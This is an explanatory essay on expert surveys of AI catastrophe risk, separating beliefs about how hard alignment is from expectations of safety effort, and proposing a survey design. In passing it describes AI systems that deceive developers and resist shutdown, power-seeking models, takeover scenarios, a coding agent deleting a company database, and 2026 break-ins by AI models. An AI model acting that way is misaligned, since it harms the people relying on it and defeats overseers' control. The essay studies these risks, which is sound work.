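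Another respondent, who answered 68% and 63%, counted the same kind of failure under the research question. They said their 68% included cases where some people did enough research but others didn't know about it, didn't care or applied it incorrectly. Expecting a solution to go unused would therefore widen the gap between the MIRI researcher's two answers but narrow the gap between this respondent's.

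An OpenAI researcher answered 15% to the research question and 30% to the other, imagining that the 10,000 researchers would hand over a blueprint that AI developers might ignore. The respondent said the first answer would also have been about 30% if the 10,000 researchers had built the AI system themselves over 200 years. That change would close the 15-point gap without any change in how hard the respondent thought alignment was.

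Five people gave a higher answer to the research question. If C were zero, their answers would imply a negative remaining risk, which is impossible. Some of them explained that they were counting other dangers, which made C larger than B. One, who answered 73% and 70%, thought technical research could also solve AI problems unrelated to alignment. Another, who answered 10% and 5%, thought a truly massive project might find technical ways to fix failures of coordination between people.

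The misalignment question could also be read in more than one way. One respondent at the Future of Humanity Institute answered 10% and 50%, but said that the 50% included futures where AI never became advanced enough to deliver what people wanted. Under the narrow reading they considered most plausible, they would have answered about 15%, which would shrink the gap between their two answers from 40 percentage points to 5.

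One reader wondered whether some of the highest numbers came from people who had estimated how likely a loss would be if there were too little research. For example, if there is a 40% chance of too little research, and a 50% chance that this would lead to a loss the project could have prevented, the answer to the research question should be 20%, but someone who assumed there would be too little research would say 50%. Another reader replied that they knew at least one person who really was that pessimistic.

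The medians also depended on who replied. The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave an average of 80% on the misalignment question, compared with 21% for the six at OpenAI. If more people at one organization had answered, the medians could have moved without anyone changing their mind.

Bensinger's survey is still more informative than one that asks only for the overall risk, because it asks people to imagine a particular amount of research. But it doesn't specify whether anyone would use that research, and respondents made different assumptions about this. Other surveys have held effort fixed more directly.

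### Do these surveys presuppose the risk?

Some AI researchers think the Expert Survey on Progress in AI makes disaster look more plausible than it is. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in 2023 after reading the questions. He objected that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume machines would eventually outperform humans at everything. He thought almost any answers to those questions could support alarming conclusions.

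The objection is strongest for the question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. Its 5% median is conditional on such machines existing, so quoting it as the overall risk leaves out the chance that they won't. The three versions of the extinction question don't include that assumption, and respondents could answer zero. But a survey organizer can change people's answers just by drawing their attention to a possibility, and the higher estimates for loss of control may be an example of this.

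Grace and colleagues acknowledge that wording can change answers dramatically. They cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as a fatal lightning strike. Grace doubts that this explains the survey results. Respondents who meant a tiny chance would probably write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and those who have thought most about the subject give similar or slightly higher estimates.

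Worried people might also have been more likely to take part. Grace answers that the invitation didn't mention risk, that the organizers paid people to respond, and that about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that a small group of committed pessimists didn't produce the result. It doesn't resolve the problem that Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out, which is that the organizers hadn't included the main AI ethics conferences.

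Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such vague questions distract people from more urgent problems. AI Impacts accepts that it isn't clear what outcomes respondents have in mind, and warns that people may shorten the results to a "risk of extinction". *The AI Risk Spectrum* does this by reporting the 14.4% average from the 100-year version as the risk of extinction, leaving out disempowerment.

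Grace gives two reasons for asking anyway. First, the survey showed that some people who work in AI are worried about existential risk, when it had often been assumed that none were. Second, policymakers have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people may be better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She recommends treating the answers as a reason for more careful analysis rather than acting on the exact numbers.

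Her first reason holds up even though the questions mix difficulty with effort. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of disaster is taking the danger seriously, whether they fear an unsolvable problem or careless companies. Dietterich's complaint that most respondents aren't doing a careful risk analysis matters more when a government has to choose between paying for research and negotiating a slowdown. Respondents never had to say how much safety work they expected, or how much their answer would change with more.

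## Questions that hold effort fixed

A survey can measure beliefs about difficulty only if respondents know how much effort to assume. Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey specified the level of research effort but not whether anyone would use the results. A large expert study published in 2026 and an informal online exercise from 2020 each compared the risk at two levels of effort. Neither included a question about how likely those levels were, so the answers can't be combined into an overall risk estimate.

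### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study included 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 kinds of risk, but the experts estimated severity only in fields they knew.

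For each risk, under each of two scenarios, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur within five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Under "Business as Usual", organizations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "Pragmatic Mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

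The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 for the risks closest to a failure of alignment, and for competition.

| Risk | Experts who listed this field | Business as Usual | Pragmatic Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition that makes unsafe releases more likely | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

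The experts thought mitigations would remove a little under half of the risk from misaligned goals and from dangerous capabilities. Their estimate of the risk from competition fell by more than half, perhaps because a scenario in which companies and governments make an effort already assumes that competition hasn't stopped them. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

These figures cover much more than an irreversible loss of human control. One expert described a coding agent that deleted part of a company's database during a task, and imagined the same thing happening to a government agency's passenger records. An accident like that could count as catastrophic if it cost enough, even if people stayed in charge, so the 9% is not comparable with Lifland's estimates of takeover risk.

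Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people to a number whose practical meaning even experts wouldn't know. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different policies, and the written comments suggest that this happened. One expert thought much of the reduction in misalignment risk would come from slowing AI progress and forcing companies to adopt measures such as basic internal security. Another expected current pragmatic approaches to reduce the risk by only a relatively small amount. These two experts might agree about what a slowdown would achieve and disagree only about whether "pragmatic" approaches include one.

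The five-year limit makes slowdowns especially hard to interpret. If a delay moved the most dangerous period from 2029 to 2031, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 would fall even if the eventual danger stayed the same. An expert who imagined a slowdown could therefore have given a lower figure without thinking the extra time would help solve alignment.

The same people rated both scenarios, so differences between groups of respondents can't explain the gap. But respondents who see both scenarios can easily tell which one should look safer. Saeri and colleagues point out that larger reductions may partly reflect higher starting figures, which have more room to fall, so the size of a reduction is an uncertain guide to how well experts think mitigations would work.

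If the two scenarios were equally likely and nothing else could happen, the misalignment figures would imply an overall risk of 13%. But "cost-effective" efforts probably exclude the most demanding options, such as a ten-year delay, so the study provides little evidence about the risk when effort is very high.

### With and without the alignment community

In November 2020, the LessWrong post *AGI Predictions* let readers record probabilities for a list of questions about AGI. One question was whether AGI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the destruction of humanity's long-term potential), assuming that everyone then working on alignment continued. A companion question assumed that the alignment research community, including the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, would immediately stop all work aimed directly at AI safety.

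According to comments on *AGI Predictions* (2020), the highest early answers to the first question were 85%, 80% and 76%. Other readers answered 58%, 53% and 40%. The reader who answered 40% gave 70% for a world without the community's work, then lowered that to 60% after remembering that researchers outside the community would continue working. Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, answered 53% with the community's work and 93% without it.

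Another reader objected that Kokotajlo's answers gave the community too much credit. If a catastrophe would happen 93% of the time without the community and 53% of the time with it, the community prevents about 43% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur (40 ÷ 93). The remaining 7% has to cover every other way humanity might avoid catastrophe, including that the worry is mistaken or that the engineers building AI solve the problem themselves. The reader argued that engineers have to make AI do what people want anyway, because a system that doesn't is of little use. If alignment is easy enough for a small community to make such a difference, other people should have a good chance of solving it too.

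Kokotajlo replied that he had answered quickly and might have made a mistake, but on reflection he kept the 7%. He thought that without the community, fewer capable people would work on the problem, and they would take it less seriously. He was less sure of the 53% and said he might be too optimistic about a world where the community continued. But he was encouraged that OpenAI and DeepMind were taking safety somewhat seriously because members of the community worked there.

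His reply helps explain the large gap, because the community's influence on companies counts as part of its contribution. But the question doesn't specify whether companies would hire replacements or abandon safety work if their safety teams stopped working. Someone who assumed that companies would hire replacements would estimate a smaller gap than Kokotajlo did, even if both thought alignment was equally hard. Another reader lowered their answer after realizing they had misread the question as describing a world where nobody cared about safety.

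For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked them to imagine that the safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and to explain how. Their answers included technical solutions, sensible regulation and a stronger safety culture among AI researchers. "The community's work" can therefore mean finding a method or persuading others to use one, and a question about effort needs to cover both.

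### A set of questions

The following question set is an original proposal that nobody has tested on respondents. It begins with four levels of effort, each describing the period from now until AI beats top human experts at nearly all mental work.

| Level | Technical safety researchers | Share of research computing used for safety | Delay, for all frontier developers | Use of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
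| Low | 500 | 2% | None | Developers use only methods that cost them nothing |
| Moderate | 2,000 | 6% | 1 month | Developers accept up to 5% higher running costs |
| High | 10,000 | 25% | 12 months | Developers must use the best known methods, even if running costs rise by half |
| Very high | 50,000 | 50% | 10 years | Developers must use the best known methods, whatever they cost |

Current effort is between low and moderate, with about 600 technical safety researchers in 2025 and a safety share of about 6% at Anthropic. The computing share includes computing power for AI systems that do safety research. The delay is relative to the fastest pace developers could manage.

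Respondents then answer these questions:

1. Suppose an outside authority could guarantee this level of effort, however hard alignment turned out to be. What would be the probability of an irreversible loss of human control to misaligned AI before 2100? (Respondents answer once for each level.)
2. Which level will the real world come closest to? Divide 100% among the four levels and "something else".
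3. What is the overall probability of an irreversible loss of human control to misaligned AI before 2100, with nothing assumed about effort?

Anyone who gives some probability to "something else" describes what they have in mind and estimates its risk. One example would be a permanent ban on very capable AI. Without this option, the answers might not cover every possible future, which would make the sum unreliable.

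The organizers weight each risk by the probability of its effort level and compare the total with the third answer. They should expect small differences from rounding. If a respondent rounds every risk, including the overall one, to the nearest 5%, the total can differ from the overall answer by up to 5 percentage points even when the underlying beliefs are consistent.

### When the answers do not add up

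Suppose a respondent called Ines gives these answers and then puts the overall risk at 20%.

| Level | Risk at this level | Probability of this level | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 30% | 18 points |
| Moderate | 40% | 45% | 18 points |
| High | 20% | 20% | 4 points |
| Very high | 10% | 5% | 0.5 points |
| Total | | 100% | 40.5 points |

Her other answers imply a risk about twice as high as the one she stated. This doesn't yet prove she contradicted herself, because the risks in those answers assume a guaranteed level of effort, and she may expect people to try harder if alignment is harder.

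To test this explanation, the organizers ask what risk she would expect if each level of effort came about without a guarantee. She answers 55%, 38%, 24% and 15%. These estimates are higher than her earlier ones for the high levels of effort and lower for the low levels. Their average, weighted by the same probabilities, is 39%. A link between effort and difficulty therefore explains only 1 or 2 percentage points of the gap, and at least one of her answers has to change.

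Ines has three options, and each leads to different advice. She could keep her risks and change her forecast, but to reach about 20% she would need to put something like 85% on the top two levels, where she had put 25%. She should then think the world is already likely to make a large effort. She could instead keep her forecast and halve all four risks, in which case moving from moderate to high effort would reduce the danger by 10 percentage points instead of 20. Or she could accept that her overall risk is about 40%, which would mean that a large effort would help a great deal but probably won't happen.

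When the organizers ask, Ines explains that for the overall question she pictured governments stepping in after a frightening accident. For the forecast, she thought about how companies behave now and forgot about the accident. Her 20% was actually her estimate of the risk in a world that makes a high effort. She decides that an accident is possible but that governments might not respond, and changes her forecast to 20%, 35%, 35% and 10%. The implied risk is now 34%, so she raises her overall answer to 34%.

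It matters that she reconsidered everything instead of just replacing the last number. In the 2020 exercise, readers estimated the overall probability of catastrophe, the probability that economic growth would speed up gradually, and the risk of catastrophe with and without a gradual speed-up. One reader noticed that three of these answers determine the fourth. Their intuition for the fourth was 41%, but the other three implied 47.6%, so they decided to enter that instead. Another reader replied, in the comments on *AGI Predictions*, that the order of the questions was arbitrary, so the last answer was no more likely to be wrong than the others. It would be better to adjust all four until they were consistent and as close as possible to what the person believed.

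Agreement between the answers shows only that a respondent is consistent. Someone could pass the check while being badly mistaken about both alignment and politics.

### Reasons for the wording

The question includes an outside authority to show that the level of effort is fixed by assumption, so that respondents don't treat a ten-year delay as a sign of unusual cooperation or an earlier disaster.

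The instructions should also specify that developers use the same general kind of AI as they otherwise would, that relations between countries don't change for other reasons, and that researchers are as talented as one would expect for a group of that size. The delay applies to every frontier developer, so respondents don't have to guess whether a reckless rival gets ahead. The 2100 deadline is late enough that, for most respondents, a ten-year delay won't just push the danger past it.

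Half the respondents, chosen at random, should estimate the risks before forecasting effort, and the other half should do the reverse. Someone who has just predicted that companies will cut corners may be more pessimistic about what careful companies could achieve. If the two halves give noticeably different risks for the same level of effort, the order has influenced them. A survey as small as Bensinger's would have 22 people in each half and could detect only a large effect.

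Respondents should give their first answers without seeing anyone else's. On LessWrong, readers could see who had voted for what before voting themselves, and one commenter warned that this could influence them. The Delphi method avoids this by collecting a first round of answers before sharing any. It also asks for written explanations, which are worth copying because a sentence about what someone pictured at each level would reveal many misunderstandings.

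### Costs and limits

The full set asks for as many as 15 numbers, including the follow-up, while most surveys ask for one. Busy respondents may give up or answer carelessly. Saeri and colleagues chose not to divide their 24 risks more finely because it would have asked too much of the experts, and even so about a fifth of them didn't complete all three rounds. A shorter version could use only the 12-month delay and ask for four numbers: the risk with the delay, the risk without it, the probability of such a delay, and the overall risk. These are enough for a consistency check, but they wouldn't show what ten years might achieve.

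Some scenarios will seem unrealistic to respondents. For example, nobody can guarantee that every frontier developer will delay for ten years. Respondents who find such a world hard to reason about may instead estimate the risk in a more believable one, such as a world with a treaty that countries gradually abandon. Their written explanations would help organizers notice this, but organizers would still have to decide whether to drop those answers or ask again.

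The exact numbers in each level may also suggest false precision. This objection is serious, and it is why the Delphi study used brief wording. Few people have a clear idea of how 10,000 safety researchers would differ from 50,000. Respondents might notice that the levels are in order and write down steadily falling risks without thinking about any of them. Showing each person only two levels, chosen at random, would make this harder, but it would also make it impossible to check whether a person's answers are consistent across all the levels.

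Vague wording causes problems too, as the disagreement over "pragmatic" shows. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* describes an earlier exercise on when AGI would arrive, in which participants also forecast slightly different things because the question wasn't precise. A pilot could help find a compromise. Saeri and colleagues had six experts think aloud while completing a draft of their survey, and changed the definition of catastrophic financial loss as a result. The same method could show whether people use the number of researchers when they judge a level, or look only at the delay.

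Finally, any description of effort will go out of date. If someone repeated the Delphi study now, "existing practices" would no longer mean what it did in the autumn of 2025, before companies paused training runs and signed the White House accord. Headcounts will probably age fastest, because 10,000 human researchers might later be directing millions of AI agents or have little left to do. The length of the delay and the cost developers will accept should keep their meaning for longer. When organizers have to update a level, they could give half the respondents the old wording and half the new for one round, so that nobody mistakes a change in the question for a change of opinion.

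## Where optimists and pessimists agree and where they differ

Nobody has put a full set of questions like these to the best-known optimists and pessimists about AI, so comparing them means reading what each has written and working out how much effort they assumed. Even some of the most pessimistic writers think people could solve alignment, and some of the most optimistic stress that nobody has solved it yet.

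### Pessimists who think the problem is solvable

In MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments soon adopt an aggressive policy response. This estimate applies only to a world that makes little effort, though people could easily quote it as MIRI's overall P(doom). Someone who accepted a 90% risk in that world, but thought an aggressive response had a 30% chance of happening and would lower the risk to 20%, would put the overall risk at 69%. (The 30% and 20% are invented for illustration.)

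MIRI's reasons concern both difficulty and effort. It expects training to produce unpredictable substitutes for the intended goal, much as evolution gave humans a taste for sugar and fat instead of a desire to eat healthily. Many problems also appear only once a system is capable enough to be dangerous, when developers may not get a second attempt. As for effort, MIRI thinks AI companies and researchers aren't approaching the problem effectively or seriously. But it expects that safer ways of building AI exist in principle, and calls them a long-term hope.

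MIRI's technical governance team has proposed the kind of effort that might be enough. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call for the United States and China to lead a halt until researchers solve the critical alignment problems, which could take decades. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than many near-frontier models of 2025 needed. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms.

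The halt would have to be global because partial halts would gain so little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain about six months by pausing alone, and that an American-Chinese agreement without enforcement elsewhere would gain a couple of years. They also want to stop before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, so humans would have to do most of the alignment work. The AI Futures Project's ten-year slowdown instead depends on AIs to do research, and Kokotajlo thinks ten years would probably be too short for humans alone.

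Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement they propose doesn't exist yet, but they don't estimate how likely it is to appear or how much risk would remain after a halt lasting decades. MIRI has published a figure for the low-effort end of its curve, but neither of these two texts contains one for the high-effort end.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI calls it "flatly false" that he considers alignment extraordinarily difficult. He compares alignment to mastering a normal scientific field, as humanity has done many times. He was pessimistic because almost nobody seemed to be working on the parts he considered central.

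The main one is that a system's abilities may carry over to new situations when its good behavior doesn't. Soares imagines a company that trains an AI to follow instructions, accept being shut down and answer moral questions well, and decides that alignment is easy. Then the system becomes able to master fields far from its training. Its skills still work there, because many tasks reward the same accurate reasoning. But nothing comparable pushes it toward what its developers want, so it begins to resist shutdown and deceive them.

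If Soares is right, a thousand extra researchers would achieve little unless they worked on this problem. A curve for total effort would be almost flat, while one for well-directed effort might rise steeply. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) calls alignment "a solvable problem, if we get our act together", but makes the related complaint that far fewer people were working on it than outsiders assumed and that their research was not on track.

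### Optimists who think the work is unfinished

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky argued in *Success without dignity* that humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the alignment field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He saw this as a reason for hope, but not for relaxing. His view is hard to compare numerically with MIRI's, because a risk just above 90% leaves almost a 10% chance of survival, which some people would also call a real chance. A clearer difference is that Karnofsky thought modest improvements would each help somewhat, whereas MIRI doubts that anything short of a halt would be enough.

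Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, is hopeful for newer reasons. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he describes tests in which one AI agent tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another model judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models became much better aligned during 2025. Some fairly simple training data nearly eliminated harmful behavior by models working as agents, which Leike had been nervous about earlier in the year. He says he has never been more optimistic about alignment.

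Leike still calls the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved problem. Researchers can read and understand what today's models do, and many current methods depend on this. He hopes humans won't have to align superintelligence directly. They would only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. That AI could then work on the harder problem. Leike worries that faster AI progress could leave too little time for this. He gives neither a probability of success nor a forecast of how much work developers will do.

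Four years earlier, Soares had explained why results like Leike's wouldn't reassure him. He expected models to improve on measures of alignment before the dangerous change, and thought this would create a false sense of security. Better test scores are therefore consistent with both views. Leike and Soares disagree about what happens when models become much more capable than the people checking them. Leike expects a continuous transition in which developers can keep adjusting their safeguards, while Soares expects a sharp jump.

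The break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026 happened after Leike wrote. They show that good results on one set of tests don't guarantee good behavior elsewhere, which supports Soares's view. But the companies could still investigate the failures and change their training, as Leike would expect, so the incidents don't settle what would happen with a much more capable system.

Hubinger considers current models fairly well aligned too, but in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he is more worried than Leike about what comes next. In early 2024 he estimated how likely each of three causes of misalignment was to be catastrophic:

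| Possible cause | Hubinger's estimate in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% |
| Later training with rewards accidentally favors a misaligned personality | 10–15% |
| Training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, favors models that seek power | 20–25% |

He has since lowered the estimate for text prediction to 1–5%. Developers have already seen misaligned personalities, but only ones that were easy to spot. He still worries most about long real-world tasks, which he thinks developers had hardly begun training on in late 2025.

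If the three causes were independent, the 2024 figures would give a 32–43% chance that at least one would be catastrophic. Hubinger doesn't combine the estimates or specify how much safety work they assume, so this range can't be attributed to him as his P(doom). He describes the work that remains, including better interpretability and ways to oversee AI whose actions humans can't check. He also wants researchers to deliberately build misaligned models to study, partly because clear evidence of danger could persuade the rest of the world to invest more.

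Like Leike, Hubinger supports using AI to do alignment research. But he thinks humans may have to solve some of the hard problems first, since the AI doing the research must itself be aligned. He also warns that a race might leave too little time to do everything at the end.

### Who agrees with whom

Hubinger and one of his critics come close to agreeing on how hard alignment is but disagree about how hard society will try. Hubinger doesn't expect humanity to fail if alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine. The critic, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks humanity could easily fail even then unless governments and developers take the danger more seriously. For example, a company might know exactly how to align a superintelligence but skip the work because a rival was close behind. The critic's off-the-cuff estimate is a 10% chance of extinction from misalignment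 even if alignment is easy and methods that work on weaker systems also work on superintelligence.

The critic sees a much bigger danger if the methods don't carry over, because developers might not survive long enough to correct them. Later inventors could learn from the first steam-powered vehicle, which its inventor allegedly crashed into a wall because it had no brakes. This part of the disagreement is about the curve, since a problem is harder when people must solve it on the first attempt than when they can use trial and error.

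Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt disagree in the opposite way. They think a race is about equally likely, but Kokotajlo puts its risk at 90% and Greenblatt puts it at 45%. MIRI's estimate for a world without a strong policy response is close to Kokotajlo's for a race, though MIRI's is for extinction and Kokotajlo's is for a takeover. They disagree more about whether AI systems could do the necessary research during a slowdown.

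Greenblatt and Leike are both sometimes counted as optimists, but neither thinks things will go well automatically. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's view that risk is "very elastic to how much people try", alongside Leike's warning that alignment being solvable doesn't mean it has been solved. They may well agree that effort makes a large difference, but Leike gives no numbers, so it's unclear whether his estimates of risk at different levels of effort would resemble Greenblatt's.

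### Dividing a disagreement by swapping the parts

When two people give numbers for both parts, we can calculate how much of their disagreement comes from each. Nadia, from the earlier example, gives risks of 60%, 20% and 5% for low, medium and high effort, and gives those levels probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. Suppose Samir gives risks of 20%, 10% and 5% for the same levels, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. The next table combines each person's risks with each person's forecast of effort.

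| | Nadia's risks | Samir's risks |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's forecast | 51.25% | 17.75% |
| Samir's forecast | 27.5% | 11.5% |

Nadia's and Samir's overall estimates differ by 39.75 percentage points. If Nadia adopts Samir's forecast first, her estimate falls by 23.75 points, and adopting his risks then lowers it by another 16. If she adopts his risks first, her estimate falls by 33.5 points, and adopting his forecast then lowers it by only 6.25. The forecast matters less in that case because Samir thinks high effort would reduce the risk by only 15 points, compared with Nadia's 55.

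Neither order is more correct, so a fair division averages the two. The difference in their curves then accounts for 24.75 points of the gap, and the difference in their forecasts accounts for 15. Demographers use a similar method to compare countries' death rates, which can differ because one population is older or because its people are more likely to die at a given age.

Swapping can also reveal disagreements between people whose totals match. Nadia and Tom both arrive at 51%, but they disagree about both difficulty and effort. Replacing Nadia's curve with Tom's would raise her estimate by about 10 points on average, and replacing her forecast with his would lower it by about 10 points, so the two differences cancel out.

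The calculation assumes that people can change their minds about one part without changing the other. But if Nadia convinced Samir that alignment is as hard as she thinks, he might also expect frightening accidents and a stronger response to them. If his probabilities for low, medium and high effort then became 10%, 40% and 50%, his overall estimate would rise from 11.5% to 16.5%, rather than to the 27.5% implied by the table. An organizer could check for this effect by asking each person what they would forecast if they accepted the other's curve.

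The method is hard to apply to the people discussed above because most of them haven't given a full set of risks or a forecast.

### Whether people disagree about something else

Optimists and pessimists might disagree mainly about something other than difficulty and effort. Someone with no strong opinion about how hard it would be to align an AI capable of taking control could still have a low P(doom), because they think nobody will build one or that society will have a long time to adapt to it.

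Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are hard to place on the curve for this reason. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on AI's capabilities. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless institutions find better ways to run them.

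Kapoor and colleagues also argue that alignment is only one of many defenses against AI risks. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defense. One reason is that they expect highly capable models to be widely available, which would make it unwise to rely on every model being aligned. They don't say how hard alignment is or give a probability of catastrophe, so it would be a guess to count them among the people who think alignment is easy.

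Narayanan and Kapoor rejected treating AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). In the 2026 article, Kapoor and colleagues observe that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics both assume a superintelligence would overcome whatever slows change in society. If that assumption is wrong, society gets extra time without anyone agreeing to a pause. That time would be less useful if MIRI is right that a misaligned superintelligence would treat people and institutions as obstacles to get around.

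The best test of this explanation is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks in spring 2023. The concerned group were all experts in the subject, and nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization by 2100. During the project, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

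Both groups thought that someone would probably build powerful AI. The concerned group gave an 88% chance, and the skeptics 90%, that by 2100 AI would be better than humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

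Rosenberg and colleagues identify four important sources of disagreement:

- how long AI will take to become far more capable than humans in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The question about goals is mostly about how technically difficult alignment is, and the question about society's response is mostly about effort. The other two questions would remain even if everyone agreed about difficulty and effort.

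Different expectations about effort also can't fully explain the gap between the groups. If both groups agreed on how risk depends on effort, the skeptics' estimate would require the risk to fall to 0.12% or less at some level of effort. The concerned group would then have to believe that enough effort would bring the risk down to less than a hundredth of their own overall estimate. By comparison, *AI 2040* puts the risk of a takeover at 19% or more even with a verified slowdown lasting years.

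Timing could explain much more. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the concerned group saw an 80% chance that AI would become far more capable than humans by 2100, that the skeptics saw a 2% chance, and that neither group saw any danger without such AI. The risk given such AI would then be 25% for the concerned group and 6% for the skeptics. These figures differ by a factor of about four, while the groups' overall estimates differ by a factor of more than 160. The remaining difference would have to come from views on alignment, society's response or how hard it is to kill everyone.

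The two groups' estimates were closer over a longer period. The concerned group gave a median 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. This supports the idea that timing matters, but the list of outcomes was also broader and included a large fall in human well-being. In a comment on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, one reader estimated that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. Part of the original gap may therefore come from how catastrophe was defined.

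The study also contains direct evidence that expected effort affects people's estimates. Six of the concerned participants lowered their risk estimates during the project, and three of them said one reason was the growing attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. These three may have become more optimistic about society's response without thinking that alignment was any easier.

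More information about the near future wouldn't have brought the groups much closer. One of the most useful questions was whether an evaluator would find, by 2030, that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical skeptic only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The questions most informative to the concerned group were mostly about alignment, while those most informative to the skeptics were about lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power. Research that changed one group's minds might therefore do little to change the other's.

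### Tools, agents and unfamiliar ideas

Some AI experts seem to disagree about what kind of thing AI will be. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, who tended to fall into two groups. One group saw AI as a controllable tool with no goals of its own, which people could turn off if it misbehaved. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself and be hard to control.

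In the whole sample, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing machine-learning methods could produce it. The survey defined AGI as AI better than the best human scientists at research in science and mathematics. These answers fit the idea that many people are unworried because they don't expect dangerous AI soon. But the survey predates the rapid progress of 2026, which may have changed some minds. About 35% agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that misbehave, which is closer to a judgment about how hard control is.

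Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety research. Among experts who knew a fair amount about overseeing highly capable AI, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as resources and their own survival.

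Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain more of the skepticism than real disagreement does. The evidence for this is fairly weak because people who are already worried have more reason to study the subject, and many of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship program. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of only 0.23 with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in those answers. Reading a short passage about AI risk also changed opinions very little.

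The survey can't show how important expected effort is, because none of the nine statements respondents rated was about how much safety work companies or governments would do. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but that isn't a forecast of what researchers will do.

Disagreement about whether dangerous AI is coming probably explains a large part of the gap between people who are worried and people who aren't. It explains much less of the disagreement among MIRI, Kokotajlo, Hubinger and Leike, who all take the prospect of superintelligence seriously. They mostly disagree about how hard superintelligence would be to align and whether developers would have enough time.

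### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, fit all these sources of hope into one framework. They describe four ways that humanity could avoid destruction by AI over the next few thousand years:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research needed to build it.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
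- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that does have destructive goals.

To estimate the overall risk, a person estimates the chance that each of these works, assuming all the earlier ones have failed. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the risk is the product of the four chances of failure. The next table shows invented estimates for two people.

| Chance of success, if everything above it fails | Mei | Jonas |
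|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 50% | 5% |
| Alignment | 20% | 60% |
| Oversight | 20% | 16% |
| Overall risk | 29% | 29% |

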